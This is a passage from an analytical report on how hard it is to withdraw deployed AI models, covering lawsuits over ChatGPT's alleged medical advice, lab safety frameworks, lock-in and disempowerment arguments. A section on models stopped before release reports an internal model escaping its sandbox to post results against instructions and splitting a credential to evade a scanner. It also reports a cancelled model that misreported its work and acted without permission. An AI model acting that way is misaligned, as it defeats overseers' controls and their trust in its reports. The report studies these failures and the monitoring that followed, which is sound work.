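- Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student, died of an accidental overdose in May 2025. Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose* reports his parents' claim that ChatGPT refused to advise him on drug use until GPT-4o arrived in 2024, and later suggested that he take Xanax for nausea caused by another drug.
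- Alice Carrier, a 24-year-old web developer in Montreal, died in July 2025. Her mother says she expressed suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT about 41 times over 18 months.
- Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer with epilepsy, died on 12 February 2026, the day before GPT-4o left ChatGPT. Her parents allege that the model drew up a schedule for reducing her medication and discouraged her from telling her doctors, according to Black Enterprise's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication* (2026).

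If these claims are right, the rollback removed the most obvious fault and left more dangerous ones in place. The Wan case also bears on OpenAI's decision in August 2025 to restore GPT-4o for subscribers who missed it. If the model gave her any of this advice after that date, it could do so only because of that decision.

OpenAI called the Nelson and Wan cases heartbreaking and said they involved older versions of ChatGPT. Retiring a model prevents further harm from it, but the developer can still be sued over earlier harm. Nelson's parents sued three months after OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. When applying the rule above, a developer should therefore count only the harm that a withdrawal would still prevent.

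CNA's *OpenAI faces lawsuit in California court* (2026) reported that Nelson's parents also asked the court to pause ChatGPT Health, a newer service that lets people connect their medical records. If the court agreed, a lawsuit over one model would suspend another product. The parents accuse OpenAI of skipping safety tests to keep up with Google. According to complaints described by IBTimes UK, OpenAI squeezed months of planned testing into a week to launch GPT-4o a day before a Google announcement.

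State governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida did so in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. The eight states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). These suits cover OpenAI's products in general, but they cite the sycophancy of some models as evidence that the company tried to make users dependent. A model's warmth can therefore add to the legal risk of keeping it, while also making users likely to protest if it is removed.

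Courts have not yet decided how much of this harm OpenAI must pay for. On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) described the families as still learning whether the law can hold the company responsible. In April a federal judge allowed a separate suit to continue on behalf of the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself. OpenAI had argued that the suit should be dismissed because the family had another in state court, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The ruling is therefore little guide to whether ChatGPT was to blame.

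Much may depend on whether courts treat ChatGPT as a product. In *Raine*, one of the California cases, the plaintiffs argue that it is one and that OpenAI is strictly liable for its defects, which would spare them from proving negligence (*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) sets out the theory). In November, OpenAI asked a court to dismiss 41 suits over a school shooting in Canada, arguing that ChatGPT is a dynamic online service rather than a static, tangible product (Infobae, *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas*, 2026). If courts accept this, *s* will fall and OpenAI will have less financial reason to pull a harmful model. But a company that can change its service at any time may find it harder to explain why it left a known fault in place.

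OpenAI bears some of these costs even if it wins. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers, notes that defendants may have to hand over records of their design decisions, internal tests and risk assessments long before a trial. A developer that found a fault, discussed withdrawing the model and decided against it could expect plaintiffs to read that discussion.

### What the companies' frameworks promise

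Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a framework for handling severe risks from their models. These frameworks focus on dangerous abilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks, so they offer little guidance on what to do about a model that gives one person bad medical advice.

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had a section called "Restrict Deployment and Further Scaling". Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, has no section with that title and is instead built around recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap and regular Risk Reports. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research institute GovAI's analysis of the February rewrite, describes the roadmap's goals as non-binding and says Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. GovAI was particularly concerned at first that this made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable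 risks, though it noted that the company was not weakening any existing safeguard.

The rewritten policy does contain one promise that could affect a model already in use. Anthropic promises to match a competitor's safeguards if they work better and it can adopt them at a similar cost. This could lead to a new safety restriction on a deployed model, but it is less likely to lead to a withdrawal, because removing a popular model costs far more than adding a filter.

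OpenAI's recent statements deal mostly with models it hasn't released. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August 2026, responded to the Hugging Face break-in and to early evidence that GPT-6 Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cyber skills in OpenAI's framework. The company said it was strengthening its safeguards at every stage of training. A month earlier, it had written that developers need to be able to pause a model or roll it back. But a developer can have that ability for years without using it, and customers can't plan for a withdrawal unless they know what level of risk would lead to one.

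Anthropic calls its policy voluntary, so the company can change its promises when they become expensive. It is most likely to change a promise to withdraw a widely used model, because keeping that promise would cost the most.

### Two models stopped before release

OpenAI stopped two models in 2026 on its own initiative. The first was an internal model built to work alone for very long periods, which a limited number of staff were using under monitoring. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what went wrong. In one test, OpenAI told the model to post its results only on Slack. The public benchmark's instructions said to submit results on GitHub, so the model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox (the sealed environment meant to contain it) and submitted them there. In another case, a security scanner blocked the model from using a login credential,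 so the model split the credential in two and reassembled it later to get past the scanner.

OpenAI paused access and wrote new tests based on these failures. It trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks, and added a monitor that reviews the whole course of a task and can stop it. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier failures, the new safeguards caught considerably more of them, and the company judged the rest to be low-severity. One of the failures they missed was a command that would have tried to stop every program the model had permission to stop on that machine, but it timed out. OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards in the following weeks, though outsiders can't check the company's assessment.

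The pause also came too late to undo everything. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub submission, but other participants had already seen its method, and six later record-setting entries cited it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The method was a better way to train a small language model and hurt nobody, but OpenAI would have been just as unable to recall something harmful.

The second model was GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had planned to release it in October but cancelled the release in September, according to *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026), which draws on a Wall Street Journal article. The model was less likely to give up on tasks, but it was also less honest about what it had done and more likely to go ahead without asking the user's permission. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping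 a model within its instructions and stopping it from being lazy.

Both decisions caused less disruption than withdrawing a public model would have. Staff lost a research tool for a while, and customers who had been waiting for GPT-6.1 Astra could keep using the models they had. OpenAI gave up sales and perhaps some ground to competitors, but it had already spent the money on training and couldn't recover it either way. The decisions are good evidence that OpenAI will stop a model when few outsiders depend on it, but weak evidence about what it would do with the model behind ChatGPT.

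### Pulling a flagship after wide adoption

None of the withdrawals in the earlier sections is a clear case of a laboratory choosing to pull a widely adopted flagship model for safety reasons. Tay, Galactica and Fable 5 had been online for three days at most, and Anthropic switched off Fable 5 only because the government ordered it to. The April 2025 rollback left GPT-4o itself in service.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, when it was already facing lawsuits over the model. It had waited until only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, which limited the disruption. OpenAI also kept the model available in the API, which suggests that safety wasn't its main reason for the withdrawal. However, it may have considered GPT-4o risky mainly for people who confided in it through ChatGPT.

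In 2023 O'Brien and colleagues worried that companies would become less willing to pull models once much other software depended on them. The lack of a clear case of a flagship model being withdrawn for safety reasons fits that prediction but doesn't confirm it. Perhaps no flagship has yet had a fault serious enough to justify its removal. A company might also retire a model early for safety reasons and give a commercial explanation. Outsiders can't distinguish a developer that has found no danger from one that puts the risk at 8% and would act at 10%, unless developers publish both their risk estimates and their thresholds.

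## Does reversal get harder with each generation?

The cases so far don't show that each generation of models is harder to take back than the last. When few people depended on a model, its developer could remove it about as fast in 2026 as in 2016. The hardest removals involved models and features that people had used for more than a year. But each case involved only one model or feature, and users could usually turn to something else. The gravest warnings about AI concern the different task of removing a dangerous ability after many models have it.

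### The argument from reversibility

The worry about gradual deployment has four steps:

1. Releasing AI gradually is safe only if developers can undo a bad step.
2. People depend on a model more as more of them use it, and as they use it for more important work.
3. The more they depend on it, the more it costs to take back.
4. A model may therefore stay in service after its developer knows that it is dangerous.

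Two of these steps don't always hold. A developer that can't remove a model may still be able to repair or restrict it, so gradual deployment can be safe without full reversibility if the repair works. A developer may also withdraw a dangerous model even when reversal is costly, because the harm from leaving it in service may have grown too. Concluding that each generation is harder to take back also requires assuming that people depend on each generation more than on the last.

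O'Brien and colleagues come closest to making the whole argument. They thought that as dependence grew, customers, shareholders and possibly regulators would press developers not to restrict their models.

Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considers AI agents that seek power in ways their designers did not intend. He notes that deployment is often a series of small decisions, each giving a system a little more influence. He compares such agents to engineered chimpanzees, far cleverer than people, that can design vaccines and win elections for whoever uses them. Even people who knew the risk would find it hard to refuse the chimpanzees' help, because rivals who accepted it would overtake them. Carlsmith thinks it plausible that one day all reasonably cautious developers will know that some agents are dangerous, and people will still use them. He compares this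 to climate change, which has kept getting worse even though scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to agree on the problem in the 1980s.

Paul Christiano doubts that the danger would ever become so clear. In *What failure looks like* (2019), he describes a society that hands more and more decisions to AI systems trained to improve whatever people can measure. Police forces, for example, might increase the public's sense of security by hiding information about their failures. People would really get richer for a while, so they would disagree about whether anything was wrong, and a state that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. He adds that a society that handles small failures well may never see a medium-sized one that would prompt a larger response. Reducing dependence on these systems before a disaster "might itself be very expensive".

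*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to whole economies and governments. Governments have reason to look after their citizens partly because they need them to work, pay taxes and serve in the army. If AI takes over most of that work, this reason weakens, and citizens have less power to object. Companies that insist on close human oversight lose business to those that don't. The paper argues that people could lose their influence in a way that is "effectively irreversible", even if no AI system ever tries to seize power. Withdrawing a single model would not stop this.

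*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. Governments and developers did interrupt the release of particular models in 2026, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6.1 Astra, but customers could keep using other advanced models throughout.

### Older ideas about entrenched technology

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a similar problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they do, change has become slow and expensive. *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (Technology Liberation Front, 2018) quotes him: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen." Collingridge's example was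 the car, which people could easily have built and used differently in 1908, when nobody could have predicted the air pollution.

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a later article on the dilemma, attributes the difficulty of changing an established technology to groups that form around it and have an interest in keeping it. The subscribers who campaigned for GPT-4o were such a group, as were the Pentagon staff who delayed giving up Claude because they were still building workflows with it.

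For a hosted model, the dilemma applies only when users come to depend on the model before the developer finds the fault. OpenAI found GPT-4o's excessive flattery within days, before many people could have come to rely on the new version. Anthropic took 34 days to reverse a reduction in Claude Code's reasoning. By comparison, some users of the chatbot Lee Luda became attached to it in under three weeks. Better monitoring therefore helps, even if it does nothing to make withdrawal itself easier.

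Collingridge also suggested remedies. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) says that people who cite the dilemma often overlook them. They include keeping several technologies available to avoid relying on any one, and preferring many small units to a few very large ones. An organisation that keeps a second model tested and approved is following this advice.

Economists have studied a related problem called lock-in, in which people keep using a technology because so many others already do. Brian Arthur's 1989 model has two competing technologies and two groups of buyers, who arrive in random order. Suppose one group values technology A 10 points more than B, and the other group the reverse. Each earlier buyer of a technology adds 0.1 points to its value for the next buyer, for example because more accessories become available. If A happens to get more than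 100 buyers ahead, its lead is worth over 10 points, and from then on everyone buys A, including people who would otherwise prefer B. Arthur showed that one technology eventually takes the whole market, and it may not be the one that would have served people best.

Paul David gave the best-known example in 1985, the QWERTY keyboard. Typists learned QWERTY because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists knew the layout. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in 1990 that the evidence for the rival Dvorak layout was poor. A 1956 US government study had found no advantage that would justify retraining typists. Liebowitz and Margolis later argued that a market rarely stays stuck with a technology that people could profitably replace, because someone can make money by organising the switch.

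Their criticism is reassuring about ordinary changes of model. The developer of a better model has a strong incentive to help customers move, and many of the skills carry over. Verint's old prompt, for example, worked about as well on a new model as the versions its engineers had adapted. The criticism is much less reassuring about safety withdrawals, because nobody can earn money by persuading users to give up a model that serves them well but endangers other people.

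### The cases side by side

| Case | Year | Time in service | Users | What users could turn to | Time to carry out | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay | 2016 | 16 hours | Over 50,000 Twitter followers | Nothing similar from Microsoft in the US | Same day | Yes, apart from an accidental return |
| Lee Luda | 2021 | 20 days | 400,000 to 820,000 | No equivalent | About a day | Yes |
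| Galactica demo | 2022 | 3 days | No figure | The models, for researchers | Same day | Yes |
| Replika's erotic role-play | 2023 | Over a year | Up to 250,000 subscribers | No equivalent in the app | Days | No, for users who joined before February |
| ChatGPT in Italy | 2023 | 4 months | No figure for Italy | VPNs; few rival chatbots | 1 day | For four weeks, until OpenAI made changes |
| Gemini's images of people | 2024 | 3 weeks | No figure | Other image generators | 1 day | Yes, for months |
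| WizardLM-2 (open weights) | 2024 | Hours | Several known downloads | Copies of the same model | Hours, for Microsoft's own page | No |
| GPT-4o update | 2025 | 4 days | 500 million a week | The previous version | About 1 day | Yes |
| GPT-4o, first removal | 2025 | 451 days | Default model in ChatGPT | GPT-5 | Same day, without notice | No; back for subscribers within days |
| GPT-4o, second removal | 2026 | 641 days | 0.1% of users each day | Newer GPT-5 models | 15 days' notice | Yes |
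| Claude at the Pentagon | 2026 | Over a year | No figure | Rival models, after security approval | About 8 months | Yes, according to the Pentagon |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2026 | 3 days | No figure | Claude Opus 4.8 | Same day | For 19 days, until the order ended |

Six of the hosted models and features had been available for less than a month. Their developers removed each of them within about a day, and users' protests reversed none of these decisions. Four cases involved something that people had used for more than a year. Developers at least partly reversed two of those removals, a third took about eight months, and the fourth stayed in place only after users had had six months to try the replacements.

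This pattern is clear, but it comes from very few cases, and GPT-4o accounts for two of the four long-serving ones. The speed of a withdrawal is a poor measure of its cost. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 within hours because it had to obey an order, and it would have had to do the same even if millions of businesses had depended on the model.

### What confounds the comparison

The biggest problem is that later models also tended to be in service longer. All four long-serving cases date from 2023 or later, while the cases from 2016 to 2022 lasted three weeks at most. Reversal would therefore seem to get harder over the years even if its difficulty depended only on time in service.

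The quality of the substitutes also changes. Tay's users had no similar Microsoft chatbot to switch to, but they hardly needed one. By 2026 customers had more to lose when a model was withdrawn, but they could switch to one of several capable alternatives. Because better substitutes can offset the greater loss, two withdrawals ten years apart might be about equally disruptive.

Faults also differ in how soon people notice them. People notice a chatbot's racist messages on its first day, so the developer withdraws it before anyone relies on it. They notice subtler faults later, when more people rely on the model. The kind of fault may therefore explain part of the link between a model's time in service and the difficulty of reversal. A developer may also try harder to keep a product that earns money than a research demo, whatever its age.

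Two comparisons avoid some of these problems. Galactica and Fable 5 had each been online for three days, almost four years apart, and both went offline immediately. The newer model was far more capable but no harder to switch off. GPT-4o was removed twice, and only the second removal lasted, although people had by then had access to the model for 190 days longer. Something other than the model's generation or age must explain the difference, such as the warning users had received.

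### Generation, depth of use or turnover

Fable 5 was among the easiest models to withdraw, though it should have been among the hardest if reversal got harder with each generation. The developers Hua studied adopted Fable 5 almost immediately, but they returned to Opus 4.8 just as quickly and completed about as much work. After fast adoption, withdrawing a model causes lasting disruption only if people have built things that no other model can run.

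How hard reversal is seems to depend less on a model's generation than on how long people have used the model and how much they have built around it. In Kim's open-source projects, programs with fine-tuned models needed far more new code than programs that used only prompts, and at the Pentagon the programmers who had built agents stood to lose more than the analysts. Time in service matters mainly because it lets people build such things, but it can also give them time to leave, as most of GPT-4o's users did.

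A third possibility is that reversal is getting easier because models are replaced quickly. OpenAI's record in ChatGPT gives this some support, since the original GPT-5 lasted less than a third as long there as GPT-4o. Customers who expect to change models every year can prepare for it, as Verint does, and they have more models to choose from. The Pentagon now plans to use several models, as Vincent reported.

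However, some users don't accept a new model as a substitute even if it scores just as well on tests. Wu found that 28% of the #keep4o posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o complained that nothing else was equivalent. The people posting were committed campaigners, so the share among ordinary users is probably much lower.

Frequent retirements also prepare customers poorly for an emergency, when they would have to return to an older model immediately instead of moving to a newer one on a known date. OpenAI's two-generation rule normally keeps an older model available in ChatGPT, but if that model has the same fault, customers would have to switch to another company.

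### One model or a level of capability

Removing one model is a much smaller task than removing every model that can do a particular dangerous thing. In the Fable 5 case, Amazon's report contained one exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw. Anthropic tested eight other models on it, and all eight could produce the same demonstration. They included the small Claude Haiku 4.5, two models from OpenAI and Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot, a Chinese company that has published the weights of other Kimi models. To remove that ability from the market, the government would have had to withdraw at least eight more models from three companies and find any copies of weights that people had already downloaded.

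It would also have removed much that people value. A model that can find flaws in software is good at programming in general, and nobody knows how to remove the dangerous skill without weakening its other skills. Developers can use classifiers to block dangerous requests, but only on models they host.

An example with invented numbers shows how the cost of removing one model can stay flat while the cost of removing a level of capability rises. The first three rows give what each option is worth to a customer per day.

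| | Older generation | Newer generation |
|---|---|---|
| Best model | $100 | $200 |
| Closest rival | $95 | $195 |
| Best option without the dangerous ability | $60 | $100 |
| Daily loss if the best model goes | $5 | $5 |
| Daily loss if every model with the ability goes | $40 | $100 |

In this example, a study of single withdrawals would correctly find that they had become no harder. It would miss that removing the ability everywhere was getting harder, because no such removal has taken place. Each new rival makes it easier for customers to do without any one model, but adds another model that a government would have to withdraw to remove the ability.

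The best alternative to a withdrawn AI ability may also get worse over time. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies and individuals to stop investing in skills that AI will soon replace. Some Pentagon staff could go back to searching data with spreadsheets because they had done it before. One student in the South Korean study by Oh and colleagues had never done a coding assignment without ChatGPT. If many workers were in her position, withdrawing all capable models would leave employers worse off than before they adopted AI.

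Italy's 2023 block on ChatGPT came closest to such a withdrawal, but people had used ChatGPT for only four months, so the modest losses are weak evidence of what would happen after ten years of use.

A new level of capability is easiest to remove just after it first appears, when perhaps only one company has it. If Mythos 5 was as far ahead of its rivals in cyber skills as Anthropic said, the June suspension briefly took the most advanced cyber capability out of use. Open models have recently trailed the leaders by several months, and closed rivals may catch up sooner. As in Collingridge's dilemma, a government that waits for good evidence of harm may therefore not get that evidence until several companies offer the same capability.

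Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks could make this harder to notice. A jailbreak gets a low score for capability gain if people can already do the same thing with widely available tools. This makes sense when deciding whether to pull one model, since pulling it would achieve little. But as an ability spreads, the same jailbreak scores lower, although the ability is no less dangerous. A regulator that judged each model only by what it adds could approve every small increase in risk without considering whether the total risk had become too high.

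Carlsmith gives reasons to think people could still act together. Accidents at nuclear power stations led countries such as the United States to use less nuclear power, and scientists have mostly avoided human cloning. He thinks a frightening enough failure could lead to large-scale bans on some automated systems, even though such bans would seem impossible today. Neither example is a close match, though, because few people had come to depend on human cloning, and households that lost nuclear power could get the same electricity from coal or gas. Customers who lost an ability that every capable model shares would have no such replacement.

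Circuit breakers, the rules that halt stock trading when prices fall too far, are a more practical precedent. O'Brien and colleagues cite them, along with the emergency shutdown of nuclear reactors, as evidence that industries can accept sudden stops. Circuit breakers can halt a whole market because everyone has agreed to them in advance and expects trading to resume soon. AI companies and governments have no similar agreement, and one would be much harder to negotiate for a stop with no end date.

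### Harm grows with use too

Wider use also increases the harm a faulty model can do. If ten times as many people ask it for medical advice, a bad answer reaches more patients, and the developer may face ten times as many lawsuits. Although the developer has more to lose by pulling a widely used model, it also has more reason to do so.

Under the previous section's rule, a developer's threshold for pulling a model is the cost of withdrawing it divided by the harm the developer would bear. Suppose use grows tenfold from the starting point in the table below.

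| | Developer's cost of withdrawal | Harm the developer would bear | Probability above which it pulls the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $100 million | $10 billion | 1% |
| Both grow tenfold | $1 billion | $100 billion | 1% |
| Harm grows tenfold, withdrawal cost thirtyfold | $3 billion | $100 billion | 3% |
| Both grow tenfold, but the developer can pay only $50 billion | $1 billion | $50 billion | 2% |

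Dependence therefore makes a developer slower to act only if the cost of withdrawal grows faster than the harm the developer would bear. That could happen if the model gains customers and each builds more on it, or if the harm grows larger than the developer can pay for.

When harm to customers is visible, the two costs may well grow together. Carlsmith notes that the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX cost the company an estimated $20 billion directly and tens of billions more in cancelled orders. Airlines relied heavily on Boeing's aircraft, but they still had to stop flying the 737 MAX for well over a year because everyone could see what had failed and who had made it.

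The harms that Christiano and Kulveit and colleagues describe are different, because they build up across many companies' systems and no single developer would have to pay for them. A rare catastrophe has a similar effect on the threshold. One attacker with access to a dangerous model might do as much damage whether the model has a million ordinary users or a billion. Each additional user makes the model more expensive to withdraw, but once the possible damage exceeds what the developer could pay, the prospect of a larger disaster gives the developer no more reason to withdraw it.
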